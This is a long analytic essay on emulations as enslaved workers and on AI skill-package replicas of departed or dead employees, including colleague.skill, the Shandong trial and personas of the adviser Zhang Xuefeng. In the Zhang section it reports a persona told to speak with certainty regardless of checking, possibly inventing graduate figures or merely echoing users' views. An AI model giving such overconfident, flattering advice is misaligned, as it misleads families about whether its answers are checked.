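where w is the free copy's wage and c is the cost of hardware, as in Hanson's wage rule. The fraction of output lost because the slave is less motivated is d, and s is the cost of supervision. Training is left out because both kinds of worker need it.

In the earlier example, hardware costs $2 an hour and free workers earn between $2.20 and $8. If supervision is free and slaves are as productive as free workers, the owner gains 20 cents an hour at the low wage and $6 at the high one. If slaves produce 10% less, the owner loses two cents an hour at the low wage but still gains $5.20 at the high one. Hanson is right if wages fall almost to the cost of hardware. If they stop at four times that cost, which Hanson also considered possible, Caplan has the stronger case.

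A reader of *The Future of Slavery* extended the low-wage argument. If emulations earn 0.1% above subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1% of their upkeep cancels the entire gain from enslaving them, and even a tiny customer preference for products made by free workers would make free labor more profitable. The same reader then suggested how an owner could avoid the monitoring cost: raise one emulation under brutal punishment, copy it, and merely pretend that the punishment would continue. The cost of that training could be spread over a million copies.

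Low profits also don't guarantee that free workers keep their jobs. Suppose free copies insist on $3 an hour above their costs, so that they charge $5.03 once training is included. Someone with a docile template can offer the same work for $4 at a large profit, and other owners will undercut that price until it is close to $2.03. By then nobody makes much from slavery, but the free copies are out of work, so low profits could be the result of slavery having already taken over. To keep their jobs at $5.03, free copies would have to be about two and a half times as productive as the slaves. If they wanted only 20 cents above their costs, they would need to be only about 10% more productive.

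An owner may also want control for reasons unrelated to wages. A slave can't refuse or report fraudulent work, and a deleted copy can't testify. Hanson himself noted in 1994 that someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving direct physical evidence.

The power to delete copies may be the most valuable one to an owner. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) estimates that short-lived copies like Hanson's spurs, each started from a saved moment of peak alertness, might multiply output severalfold on quick tasks. Emulations that care about their own survival would try to escape, so an owner who can ignore their wishes gains far more than 20 cents an hour.

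Hanson would say that some people will happily agree to short lives, so employers would not need to force anyone. This argument holds as long as those people have the skills employers want.

Caplan and Hanson also implicitly disagree about what counts as slavery. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that an emulation is a slave at any wage if the owner of the hardware will delete it for refusing to work, because we call people slaves if someone will kill them for stopping work. The commenter made an exception for emulations that had to buy their own computing power, since running out would be more like going hungry. Hanson does not object to an emulation agreeing in advance that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. By the commenter's standard, whether many of Hanson's workers were free would depend on who owned the hardware and who turned it off.

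### Theft of a template

Copies could be enslaved through theft, even if no one volunteered and slavery were illegal. In his 1994 paper, Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, they could make millions of illicit copies and torture them into working as slaves in secret, perhaps without the original ever finding out. He thought uploads might therefore refuse to travel over a network without strong encryption, and might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

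The thief could also make a resistant copy more obedient. Hanson described trying drug-like changes or torture repeatedly from an identical starting point. If one method fails, the thief restores the file and tries another, and the copy doesn't remember the earlier attempts. Hanson didn't advocate this, and he suspected that people's values vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he expected that if it worked, someone somewhere would do it.

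Running millions of copies takes a lot of computing time, so the danger depends partly on whether thieves can also steal that time. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time. If it is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilize international politics. They tentatively favor open research and free software, but warn that openness could make things worse if computers can't be made secure. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

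Theft undermines Hanson's argument about profits. Someone who steals a copy pays nothing for training, and if the computers are stolen too, c is close to zero. At a wage of $2.20, an honest owner keeps 20 cents, while the thief keeps nearly all $2.20. Hanson's argument therefore depends on good computer security. He expects it to be available, citing operating systems with mathematical proofs of security and designs that limit what each program can do, but Caplan disagreed.

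### Copies selected for loyalty

Shulman's paper is mostly about what he calls superorganisms, clans of related emulations that are loyal to one another and ready to sacrifice themselves for the clan's aims. A clan starts with a saved version of a person, puts copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and examines the software directly for signs of disloyalty. Once it has a version it trusts, it runs copies of that version for short periods and deletes them before new experiences can change their values.

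The members would agree to all this, and Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that you survive, and slightly fewer favored the view that you die. Someone who thinks they would survive the machine may not much mind being deleted if another copy carries on.

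Loyalty would also keep copies from running away and undercutting their own clan, a problem Hanson left to contracts. Shulman expects piracy to be unusually tempting because labor would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is now. A loyal clan could limit its own numbers and collect the profits without going to court.

A docile copy of the kind Caplan has in mind works for whoever is running it, including a thief. That would make it more attractive to steal than a loyal copy, which has a reason to refuse a stranger's orders. Loyalty is imperfect protection, though, because a thief who controls everything a copy sees and hears can pretend to be the clan.

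In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that the benefits of loyalty outweigh its drawbacks. He argues that a clan working from one central version would innovate less. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily be merged again, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made humans fairly good at team loyalty, so increasing it would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He adds that clans would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from enslaving their members.

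### "Lena"

The best-known fictional treatment of these ideas is "Lena," a short story by qntm, published in 2021. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that anyone could run, taken from a man named Miguel Acevedo. Acevedo tries to stop people from copying the scan, but the courts decide he has no right to control its use. It spreads widely, partly because his copies are easier to handle than most, and operators have standard ways of keeping them docile. Over the decades the copies get worse at their jobs, because the world changes and their knowledge stops at the day of the scan.

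A drawback of the methods that Shulman and Caplan describe is that a worker whose owner keeps returning it to the same saved state stays obedient but never learns anything new. Letting it learn makes it more useful but also gives its values time to change.

qntm later wrote an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading." According to passages quoted in a Hacker News discussion, qntm meant the story to be about appetites that "already exist within human nature," and compared it to the gig economy, in which Uber drivers work for an algorithm that works for executives. Two participants in the discussion disagreed about how much the ability to quit matters, a question that is also central to Caplan's argument. One objected that drivers choose the job and can leave, and the other answered that people often choose the best of several terrible options.

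Fiction can show how such a system might work and what an operator's bland phrase such as "relatively docile" might conceal. But it isn't evidence that courts would rule that way or that the business would be profitable, because the author decided both. A Hacker News commenter noticed that the operators repeat their cooperation routine every time they start a copy, when they could do it once and save the result, as a real owner surely would.

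Caplan used fiction too, citing episodes of *The Twilight Zone* as evidence that people lose sympathy once they learn that someone is a machine. A reader countered with a story about a human wracked with guilt for hurting a little cleaning robot that shrieks and bleeds, but neither the episodes nor the story is good evidence of how people would behave.

### The dispute applied to the dead

Hanson's strongest reply fails when the person is already dead, because nobody has to persuade them to give up their brain or kill them to get it. A cryonics patient may have agreed to be revived, but that doesn't mean they agreed to work. Hanson suggested in 1994 that patients give explicit permission to become uploads, but this would help only those who did so.

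Owners can also select agreeable workers more easily from the dead than from living volunteers, who can pretend to be agreeable until they sign the contract. A dead employee may have left 30 years of appraisals and emails that show whether they worked late or went to the union. Even if the owner misjudges someone, the dead person can't refuse the job, sue, or withdraw.

Even a weak ability to object matters, and a dead person depends on someone else to object for them. The title "Lena" appears to refer to Lena Forsén, whose 1972 *Playboy* photograph became a standard test image in computer graphics without her consent. In a 2019 documentary she said it was time for her to retire from tech as well as from modeling. She couldn't control the copies, but she could say what she wanted, and researchers could choose another picture.

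The owner of a trace-based reconstruction doesn't have to look for a docile person, and can write docility into the persona instead. Igor Kiriluk's builder already uses a rule to limit how often the program mentions Kiriluk's diabetes, and could as easily remove every complaint. If the program has no experiences, making it docile enslaves nobody, though it may misrepresent Kiriluk.

Hanson's economic case for freedom also doesn't apply to a language model playing a dead engineer. He expects owners to loosen control because people do complex work better when they have some discretion and keep some of what they earn, but the model doesn't work harder for a share of the profits. Its owner may give it discretion to get better results, but has no commercial reason to pay it. Any money for the engineer's family would have to come from a contract or a law.

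## Departed employees turned into software: colleague.skill and the Shandong trial

Hanson and Caplan argued about workers who don't exist yet. In 2026, companies in China started trying to make much cruder software copies of employees who had resigned. To an employer, someone who has left resembles someone who has died, because their files remain but they no longer come to work. Unlike the dead, former employees can agree or refuse, find out what the company is doing, and sue.

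The best-known tool for this is colleague.skill, a free program that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published on March 30, 2026. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that Zhou wrote it in four hours. He wanted to preserve the understanding that is usually lost when a co-worker leaves.

### How colleague.skill turns traces into a worker

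The program produces a skill package, a folder of instructions and reference files that an AI agent loads to work in a given way. The files are text, and the host model reads them when it starts a task. Chinese media call the process "distillation," a machine-learning term for transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one, but colleague.skill doesn't train a model.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the user first gives the colleague an alias and can fill in a short profile. An early version of the program's instructions on skills.sh has fields for company, job level, role, personality type and the user's general impression of the person.

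The user then supplies the traces, which can be workplace chats, email archives, documents, screenshots or pasted text. According to Distilly's *colleague-skill* (2026), the project's description under its new name, a user of the office platform Lark only has to enter a name, and the program fetches the messages and documents. The description ranks design documents and review comments as the best material, followed by replies in which the person made a decision, with casual group chat last.

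From this material, the host model extracts the person's working method, including procedures, technical standards and rules of thumb, and writes it to a file called work.md. It separately extracts the person's manner, such as how they phrase things and when they push back, and writes that to persona.md. Both are text files that anyone can open and edit. The replica's persona consists of both files, not just persona.md.

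The program combines the two files into SKILL.md, which the agent loads. It also makes a version with only the method and another with only the manner, so an employer can keep a colleague's standards without copying a sarcastic manner. Two smaller files record the version history and which agents can run the package.

Users correct the replica in plain language. If someone objects that "he would not say that," the program stores the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and the agent follows this example from then on. For instance, a user might point out that the replica apologized for missing a deadline, whereas the colleague never apologized and only gave a new date. If the complaint is about the work itself, the program rewrites the relevant section of work.md or adds a new one. It saves the old version first so the user can restore it.

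The corrections come from whoever uses the package, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they can introduce the editor's bias. For example, a manager who wanted a more agreeable engineer can correct the software version to be more agreeable, and the engineer is no longer there to object.

### What a replica of a code reviewer captures

A code reviewer checks other programmers' changes before they go into a product. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the reviewer looks at security first: whether the program verifies who is making a request, rejects malformed input, and limits how many requests someone can send, and whether it exposes sensitive data. If the reviewer's old comments show these priorities, the package can state them as a checklist for an agent to apply to every change.

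The package is much less likely to capture what the reviewer never wrote down. Suppose she approved most changes without comment because she knew which colleagues tested their work, but carefully checked anything involving an old billing system that had once failed badly. The program may turn that failure into a rule if an incident report describes it, but if she only remembered it, the replica will treat the billing system like any other code. The replica also learns nothing from later failures unless somebody adds new material.

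The project's demonstration shows that a convincing replica may need little information about the person it copies. It imitates a programmer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When a user asks it to review a design, its reply criticizes the lack of context, identifies an inefficient database query and calls for a standard format for replies. When the user asks whether it caused a bug, it replies that other people's changes might be responsible. The only inputs listed are a job level, a personality type, a company style and the label "blame-shifter." If the program had nothing else, the host model found the inefficient query using its general knowledge of programming, and the label produced the excuses.

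On May 28, 2026, the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and its gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. A star is a bookmark that takes one click. Zhou and colleagues use these numbers only as evidence of how widely people had shared the project. They did not measure how well the packages do a job or how faithfully they imitate anyone. They propose testing whether a replica catches the same problems as the original reviewer, and comparing the full package with the method-only and manner-only versions. Such a test should also include the host model with no package.

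### The Shandong trial

The most widely reported attempt to replace a departed employee with a software replica took place at a games-media company in Shandong, a province in eastern China. The company built the replica from a former human-resources employee's chat logs and work documents and used it to continue routine office tasks. Press accounts differ on several details.

| Account | The employee | Tasks | Staff's judgment |
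|---|---|---|---|
| City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) | "her" | HR questions, meeting invitations, spreadsheets | "a bit dumb" |
| The Jerusalem Post | "he" | consulting, interview invitations, slides, spreadsheets | "a bit clumsy" |
| Hou | "his" | routine questions, calendar invitations, slides, spreadsheets | less smart than the real person |

Most of these differences probably come from translation. "He" and "she" sound the same in spoken Chinese, and "dumb" and "clumsy" may be two translations of the same remark. More importantly, City News Service writes that the company built a replacement instead of hiring one, whereas The Jerusalem Post quotes a current employee who called it a bold internal test. If it was only a test, a human may still have been doing most of the job.

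All three accounts say that the former employee consented, and City News Service adds that the employee found the replica "kind of fun." None mentions a fee, an error rate, or the number of hours the replica saved, and the judgments of its work come from unnamed staff. The trial is reasonable evidence that a company can use a crude replica with the person's agreement, but it doesn't establish that the replica could do the whole job, or that it needed this employee's traces to make a spreadsheet.

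### Workers asked to build their own replacements

Other employers have started collecting material before the worker leaves. The best-documented case is Meta, which announced a program in April 2026 to record US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks to train AI agents. De Stefano notes in *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time* that Meta has said it won't use the data to evaluate performance. Luo, Tang and Han report in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* that the program coincided with mass layoffs and that employees called the company an "employee data extraction factory." But Meta seems to want agents that are generally good at office work, not a replica of any one person.

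The evidence from China is more personal but harder to check. Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package* describes what happened to Hu Yuxuan, who works at an unnamed internet company in Beijing. Early in 2026, the company required everyone in its core departments to feed records of their work to agents that could learn to imitate them. Luo and colleagues quote a student, under a pseudonym, who took an internship writing animation scripts and found that the job was teaching an AI to write them. She could often have written them faster herself. Neither account shows that anyone lost a job to their own replica.

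The most alarming claim, that a company had an employee train an AI and then fired them, has the weakest evidence. *AI replicas of workers spark debate on cyber immortality* (Chen, 2026) mentions a social media post by someone who said this happened to them, but labels the claim unverified. In the same article, Li Qiang, a vice-president of the recruitment site Zhaopin, says that a small number of companies have introduced colleague.skill. He doesn't expect it to cause more layoffs soon, because the replicas can handle only standardized tasks.

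Some workers have responded by making their documents less useful. Within days of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool that rewrites a document so that it looks complete but no longer contains the expertise. When China Daily tested the tool on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, it replaced the advice with a statement that openings can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

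Cullen and Li (2025) found similar behavior in a large online survey experiment, in which full-time US workers held back expertise once they knew it could train AI. In the paper's economic model, workers stop holding back if they each own their data. But each worker's data strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the others, so all of them may end up worse off. This resembles Hanson's contract lawyer, whose willingness to be copied drives down the pay of lawyers who refuse.

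### Who owns what a worker leaves behind

An employer can argue that it owns the designs and review comments it paid for, and that if a new employee may read them to learn the job, software should be allowed to do the same. Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer quoted in the China Daily article on cyber immortality, agrees that designs and technical plans made as part of someone's duties belong to the company. But he regards the employee's habits of thought, way of communicating and experience as private, and says the company can't train an AI on the employee's data without their knowledge. Yu Zehui, another Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that a contract giving the company all "work products" doesn't automatically let it use someone's personality traits for AI training indefinitely.

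The hardest question is who owns know-how that the worker never wrote down. In *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护* (刘, 2026), an article on employees' digital rights, the labor scholar Fan Wei argues that this tacit knowledge belongs in principle to the worker. The law professor Chen Bing says the company could make reasonable use of know-how that came mainly from its resources and the core duties of the job, but would need consent and should pay if the know-how mainly reflected the worker's character and creativity.

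This division is difficult to apply to the code reviewer. The company may own each of her comments, but she never wrote down the priorities that connect them. She may have learned them from the company's failures or brought them from an earlier job. colleague.skill infers these priorities and writes them in a new document, and it is unclear who owns that document. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) argues that wages buy labor without transferring this kind of judgment. An employer could reply that it hired her for her judgment. That entitles it to her judgment while she works there, but it is much less clear that her salary also paid for the use of a model of it after she leaves.

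Workers also have an argument under China's Personal Information Protection Law, since chats, emails and work habits can count as personal information. Employers can process some staff data without consent if this is necessary for managing personnel. Wang Yegang, a law professor in Beijing, thinks that requiring employees to train an AI with their own skills is generally not necessary for that purpose. Luo and colleagues describe the question as intensely debated for former employees' old data. Some lawyers warn of up to seven years in prison, but The Jerusalem Post links that penalty to especially serious cases of selling or providing personal information. It might not apply to a company that only kept a former employee's files and used them internally.

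Courts have been fairly clear about voices and faces. *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (骆, 2026) reports a case from Hangzhou in which a company owned the recordings a performer had made at work. After the performer left in 2024, the company used an AI version of the voice for a virtual character in livestreams and shopping-mall displays. The court ruled that owning the recordings didn't give the company the right to make an AI copy of a recognizable voice. It ordered the company to stop, apologize and pay 20,000 yuan, a fifth of what the performer had asked for.

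*公司未经同意用离职员工肖像打广告？* (吴, 2026) describes a Shenzhen case in which a company kept using a promotional video for almost a year and a half after the employee in it had left. The judge explained that permission to use an employee's likeness ends with the employment unless the two sides agree on a term. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports national guidelines from September that forbid recognizable digital replicas of people without their consent.

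These rules protect a worker's identity much better than their skill. The public can recognize a voice, but hardly anyone could identify a code reviewer from a list of security checks. A company could therefore remove the reviewer's name and load only her working method, which is the commercially valuable part, with little risk of a claim about her voice or likeness. She might still have a claim over the personal data used to create it.

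In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, Yang Chen (2026) calls employee protection a "rights mirage," partly because copyright and trade-secret law often favor employers. Even a worker with a good claim may be unable to prove it. Yu told Luo and colleagues that many companies won't admit whose data they used, and former employees can no longer access the company's systems.

### If the employee has died

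One of the main harms that these lawyers and scholars want to prevent, damage to a worker's job prospects, does not affect the dead. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that copying a worker's skills makes the company's data more valuable while potentially making the worker less employable. He wants workers to receive a share, which he calls a data dividend. A living code reviewer may have to compete with her own replica for a new job, but if she has died, her family has no obvious claim to a dividend meant to compensate for damaged prospects. They have a much better claim if the dividend is payment for the use of her skill.

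Death also removes the person most likely to notice and object. The Shandong employee could have refused, and the Hangzhou performer recognized the voice and went to court. Luo and colleagues describe a former video editor who learned from old colleagues that her company's ads still used a clone of her voice nearly a year after she resigned. She now spends her evenings searching for more of these ads. A dead reviewer's relatives have probably never read her code reviews, so they wouldn't recognize her method if they came across it.

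The builder of Igor Kiriluk's replica needed help from Kiriluk's mother, but a company with ten years of an employee's chat logs can start without contacting the family. A sudden death may also give the company more reason to build a replica, because the employee leaves no handover notes. Strangers could make a skill package of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese admissions adviser who died in March 2026, because his books and interviews were public, but hardly anyone except the employer could make one of an ordinary HR specialist. The employer therefore faces little competition from rival versions and can keep whatever the replica earns beyond what a general AI model would.

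Someone who dies while still employed will usually not have agreed to be replicated. If courts extended the Shenzhen rule from faces to working methods, the company's permission would end when the employee died, but somebody would still have to discover the replica and bring a case.

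## Zhang Xuefeng: a dead adviser kept at work by strangers

Zhang Xuefeng did much of his work in public, unlike most employees. About two weeks after he died, independent developers were giving away software that offered advice in his name. This case is closer than the Shandong trial to the digital labor force that people fear, because the developers chose Zhang for his skill and he never agreed to it.

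### Zhang's trade and its price

Zhang advised families on how students should rank universities and majors after the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. A badly chosen list can waste a good score. The Standard's *China's controversial education influencer dies suddenly at 41* says he became famous in 2016 with a video explaining the country's top universities in seven minutes. He later founded a consultancy for university admissions and graduate-school exams.

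Zhang was blunt about money and class. Li Yuan wrote in the New York Times that he told families which majors were useless and "which dreams ordinary families could not afford" (quoted in *Zhang Xuefeng (1984-2026), guided Chinese families through the college admissions process*, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Wave of Mourning Among Test-Takers* calls him a beacon of hope for poorer students and says he had 26 million followers. Anyone could watch him for free, but personal help was expensive. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites a 2024 report that listed admissions packages associated with his service at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan, roughly $1,700 and $2,500.

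Zhang died of sudden cardiac arrest on March 24, 2026, at 41, Zou reported in *Zhang Xuefeng, exam tutor turned influencer, dies at 41* (2026). That year's gaokao was about eleven weeks away.

### How strangers rebuilt his advice

By April 9, a Chinese newspaper had tested one of the new Zhang personas. *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026) lists Zhang's livestreams, media interviews and books as the sources. Some developers fine-tuned a model on transcripts of his broadcasts, which alters the model. The version that spread on GitHub is a skill package like the ones colleague.skill produces.

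Another program generated that package automatically. According to davidlxu's *Distilling Persons into Agents*, it runs six AI agents at once to collect material on a public figure, including their writings, interviews, critics and decisions. The program keeps a principle only if the person applied it in several areas, it predicts what they would do about a new problem, and most intelligent people don't already think that way.

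Open Skill Index's *Trending-skills zhangxuefeng-skill* contains a copy of the result, with five "mental models" and eight rules of thumb. Under one rule, families should ignore the best and worst outcomes of a degree, find out where the middle half of its graduates ended up, and ask whether the student could accept that for ten years.

In one of the package's examples, a student from Henan province scored 560 and wants to study law. The agent first asks whether the family has connections in the legal profession, then considers where a typical law graduate with that score ends up. According to the package, law is worth considering if the family has connections, but otherwise teacher training or a secure public-sector job is preferable. The agent ends with a definite recommendation and some alternatives.

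The second step needs figures on graduates' jobs, but the package mostly supplies a method for using them. The host model has to recall the figures from its training, look them up or make them up. A parent will struggle to tell which, because the package's instructions tell the agent to say "definitely" and "must" and to avoid words like "maybe" and "it depends". Zhang spoke that way too, but he had spent years following the field, while the agent sounds just as confident whether or not the host model has checked anything.

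Several developers of Zhang personas told a Chinese newspaper in April that the resemblance was only 50% to 60%, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026). They had reason to overstate the resemblance, so the real figure is probably no higher. But it's hard to know what the percentage measures, since a persona could sound very much like Zhang and still recommend the wrong degree.

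### What one family got from it

Shi and DiFranzo studied how people discussed the personas on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. On September 6, 2026, they ran six searches and screened all 472 distinct posts returned. They analyzed the 115 posts directly about Zhang personas, along with 917 comments that contained text. The study can show what people argued about, but not how common each opinion was, because seven discussions supplied 591 of the 773 top-level comments. It also can't show whether the advice was good.

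The most detailed account of someone using a persona came from a student's older sibling, who posted it in July. The family knew little about admissions. The sibling bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, which came to nearly 600 scanned pages. Codex, a coding agent, extracted details such as tuition fees and earlier admission scores. It then drew up several lists of programs, using one skill package for admissions and another in Zhang's style. One list prioritized employment and value for money, and another took the student's interests into account.

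The family found programs it hadn't thought of, in areas such as supply chains and media operations. The sibling also found errors in the data and told readers to check the details. The student made the final choice. The post doesn't include the admission result.

The Zhang persona seems to have contributed mainly priorities, such as weighing tuition against the consequences of a wrong choice and working backward from likely jobs. These may well have helped, but a careful reader could probably have taken them from one of his books. The records cost money, Codex did the tedious extraction, and the family did the checking and knew the student. Nobody tried the same exercise without the persona, so it is impossible to tell how much difference Zhang's name or method made.

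One advertisement promised parents an individual consultation with Zhang at home, but added that the seller only provided installation. The parents most likely to want this service know little about admissions, so they are also the least likely to notice bad advice. One of the researchers, who has a background in computer science, helped relatives set up a Zhang persona and found its advice hard to judge. A commenter who reported using one said it only repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. That could be worse than having no adviser, since the user may mistake the agreement for a second opinion.

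Another post suggested a more modest use. The persona would first ask about the family's budget, preferred locations, unacceptable risks and plans for further study. Only then would it suggest programs, which the family would check against official sources. Wasting a few minutes on a poor question does much less harm than losing a university place because of a poor ranking.

### Knowledge that expires

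The newest of the five books behind the package came out in 2025. Universities revise their admissions plans every year, so the personas already lacked some of the information families needed in the first exam season after Zhang's death. One commenter on Xiaohongshu expected the persona's expertise to be obsolete within "one or two years." Another pointed out that the living Zhang would also have lost his value if he had repeated last year's advice.

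I think the second comment describes the job accurately. Much of Zhang's skill seems to have been in keeping his knowledge up to date, partly through contacts and experience that were never publicly recorded.

The package's advice to look at typical graduates could remain useful for decades, but its list of recommended degrees may not. The package puts computer science in its top tier for families without connections, but a section on the AI era contains a warning that basic coding jobs are in danger and advice to study computing together with AI. This update has no quotation or date, so a parent can't tell whether Zhang held this view or a developer thinks he would have.

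Keeping the persona current also makes it less like Zhang. The creator of one fine-tuned model proposed collecting other people's experiences and opinions, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. This might improve the advice, but it would be other people's advice under his name. Shi and DiFranzo note that a living adviser can explain a change of mind, but someone else has to explain a change in a persona's advice, and that person's right to speak for the dead adviser may be disputed. davidlxu raises the same problem about skill packages generally, asking whose skill a package represents after enough updates.

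Someone also has to pay for the updates. In Hanson's wage rule, the training cost per copy falls as more copies share it, but here part of that cost returns every year. If, for illustration, a year's updates cost 100,000 yuan and 10,000 families shared the bill, each would pay 10 yuan, a trivial amount compared with the 17,999 yuan price of a package. But the license on the GitHub package lets anyone copy and modify the text, so a rival could give the same updates away, and whoever paid for them would recover nothing. A commenter asked who would keep organizing all this information without payment, and for the free personas there is no obvious answer.

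### The dispute over permission

Critics called the project "cyber tomb raiding." Its defenders on Xiaohongshu replied that a free tool for ordinary families fit what Zhang stood for. One said that opposing his resurrection meant opposing families with fewer resources. Another asked how the persona differed from studying his books and then advising others, which nobody objects to.

The comparison with ordinary learning works well for Zhang's method but poorly for his name. Someone who reads his books and becomes an adviser gives advice under their own name and takes the blame if it is wrong. A developer could similarly publish a package of employment-first admissions advice that credits Zhang as a source, and poorer families would get nearly the same help. Defenders could answer that families would never find such a package or wouldn't trust it. That may be true, but then much of the value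 comes from Zhang's name, which makes it harder to argue that his heirs have no stake in how it is used.

Opponents also objected that Zhang couldn't refuse. One post said that he had spent his career helping others choose but couldn't choose whether to become an AI. A commenter worried that people would accept statements he would never have made. Others could also give him new jobs, which he could have declined when he was alive. Four posts warned about videos in which an AI Zhang claimed to predict the exam's essay topics, though knowledge of universities and careers is little help with that.

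The packages are often free, but other people can earn from them. The installer charges for setup, a user may buy a second model subscription to get better answers, and, according to one post, the creators gain attention and followers. A commenter asked whether income from Zhang's distilled ability should go to his descendants. Nothing in the free packages provides for this, and there may be little income to share because rival builders use the same public traces.

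The people best placed to speak for Zhang have said little. OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the developers had no consent and that his company was investigating. Shi and DiFranzo trace the investigation to customer service at a company he had once part-owned, which said it intended to look into the matter. Neither source reports a statement from his family. Commenters who were sure that Zhang would have approved or been horrified were guessing.

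### What his relatives can do

Article 994 of China's Civil Code protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honor and privacy, among other interests. If someone violates them, the spouse, children and parents can bring a claim. Other close relatives can do so only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead.

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court explained how courts should apply such rules to AI. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, says that the guidance creates no new law but has considerable practical authority. The guidance forbids recognizable replicas of living people made without their consent, but the position of the dead is less clear. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* says that relatives can seek damages if an unauthorized digital likeness harms the dead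 person's name, image or reputation, while Lv (2026), in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, describes the condition as an infringement of the name, likeness or reputation.

A case about Zhang could depend on whether his relatives must prove damage. If they must, a respectful persona that gives decent advice may be lawful. If the unauthorized use of his name is enough, the persona would be unlawful however helpful it was. The essay-prediction videos look easier to challenge on either reading, because a false prediction could harm his reputation. A text-only package is harder to challenge than a video, since it uses neither his face nor his voice.

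Relatives would also generally have to prove that the defendant was at fault, according to Zhao. Developers may train AI on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly objected, and Zhang can no longer object. The court also left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement, so a claim based on his books would be uncertain. But evidence would be easier for relatives to get than for a former employee, because the package openly lists the books and interviews it used.

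Zhang's relatives may not need to sue every provider. Lv reports that an AI service can avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after a notice, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But deleting a persona from one service doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem with cloned voices in advertisements, where new ads quickly replace deleted ones. They also report that lawsuits over AI cloning are slow and expensive, that often only celebrities win, and that the compensation is inadequate. Zhang's fame therefore gives his relatives a better chance of winning than an ordinary employee's family would have.

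Article 994 lets only relatives bring this claim. A student's parent who paid for bad advice might have a complaint against the seller, and a publisher might have one about copyright, but neither would be enforcing Zhang's interest in his own name. If no relative acts, the personas would continue, whether the relatives are silent because they approve, are grieving, or don't want a long court case. Even their explicit approval would not be Zhang's, though it would be better than a stranger's guess.

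### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

A company can sell the authority of dead experts in much the same way. Grammarly, which makes writing software, launched Expert Review in 2025. Paying users could get AI-generated comments on a text "inspired by" well-known scholars and writers, who had not consented. TechRound reports that the medieval historian Verena Krebs found it offering feedback under the name of David Abulafia, a historian who had died that January. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes a disclaimer that the references to experts did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement.

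Grammarly withdrew the feature soon after scholars noticed it. It had done so by March 12, 2026, and was facing a class action, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). The dead scholars benefited because the tool also used the names of living ones, who could complain on their own behalf. Grammarly controlled the only version, so it could end the service for everyone at once. No single developer can do that for Zhang, and the package doesn't also imitate a living colleague who could complain.

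### How close this comes to a labor force of the dead

Developers chose Zhang much as Hanson's firms would choose a template. He was among the most famous people in his trade, families had paid a lot for his services, and copying him cost almost nothing. Unlike Hanson's contract lawyer, he had no chance to set terms.

The resemblance is much weaker when it comes to the worker. Nothing indicates that the persona has experiences, so commenters who complain that Zhang is being kept at work after death are really objecting to strangers using his identity.

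There is also no evidence that the persona performs at Zhang's level. Nobody has published a comparison of its recommendations with his or followed students who took its advice. Families paid 17,999 yuan for an up-to-date service that could be held responsible for its mistakes. Users of the free package get Zhang's rules and tone of voice, but they have to buy the records and check the answers themselves.

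## A dead actor's voice and a dead professor's lectures: who consents and who bargains

Zhang Xuefeng never agreed to be recreated in software, whereas the actor James Earl Jones agreed to have his voice replicated, and his family supported the replica's first major use after he died. The actors' union still objected, because the replica was doing work that living actors used to do.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

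Jones voiced Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films. In 2022 he agreed to let Lucasfilm, the Disney company that makes the films, recreate the voice with AI. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* describes a deal that let Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, work from Jones's archived recordings. Jones died in September 2024. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica* calls this the first major commercial AI recreation of Jones's voice since his death.

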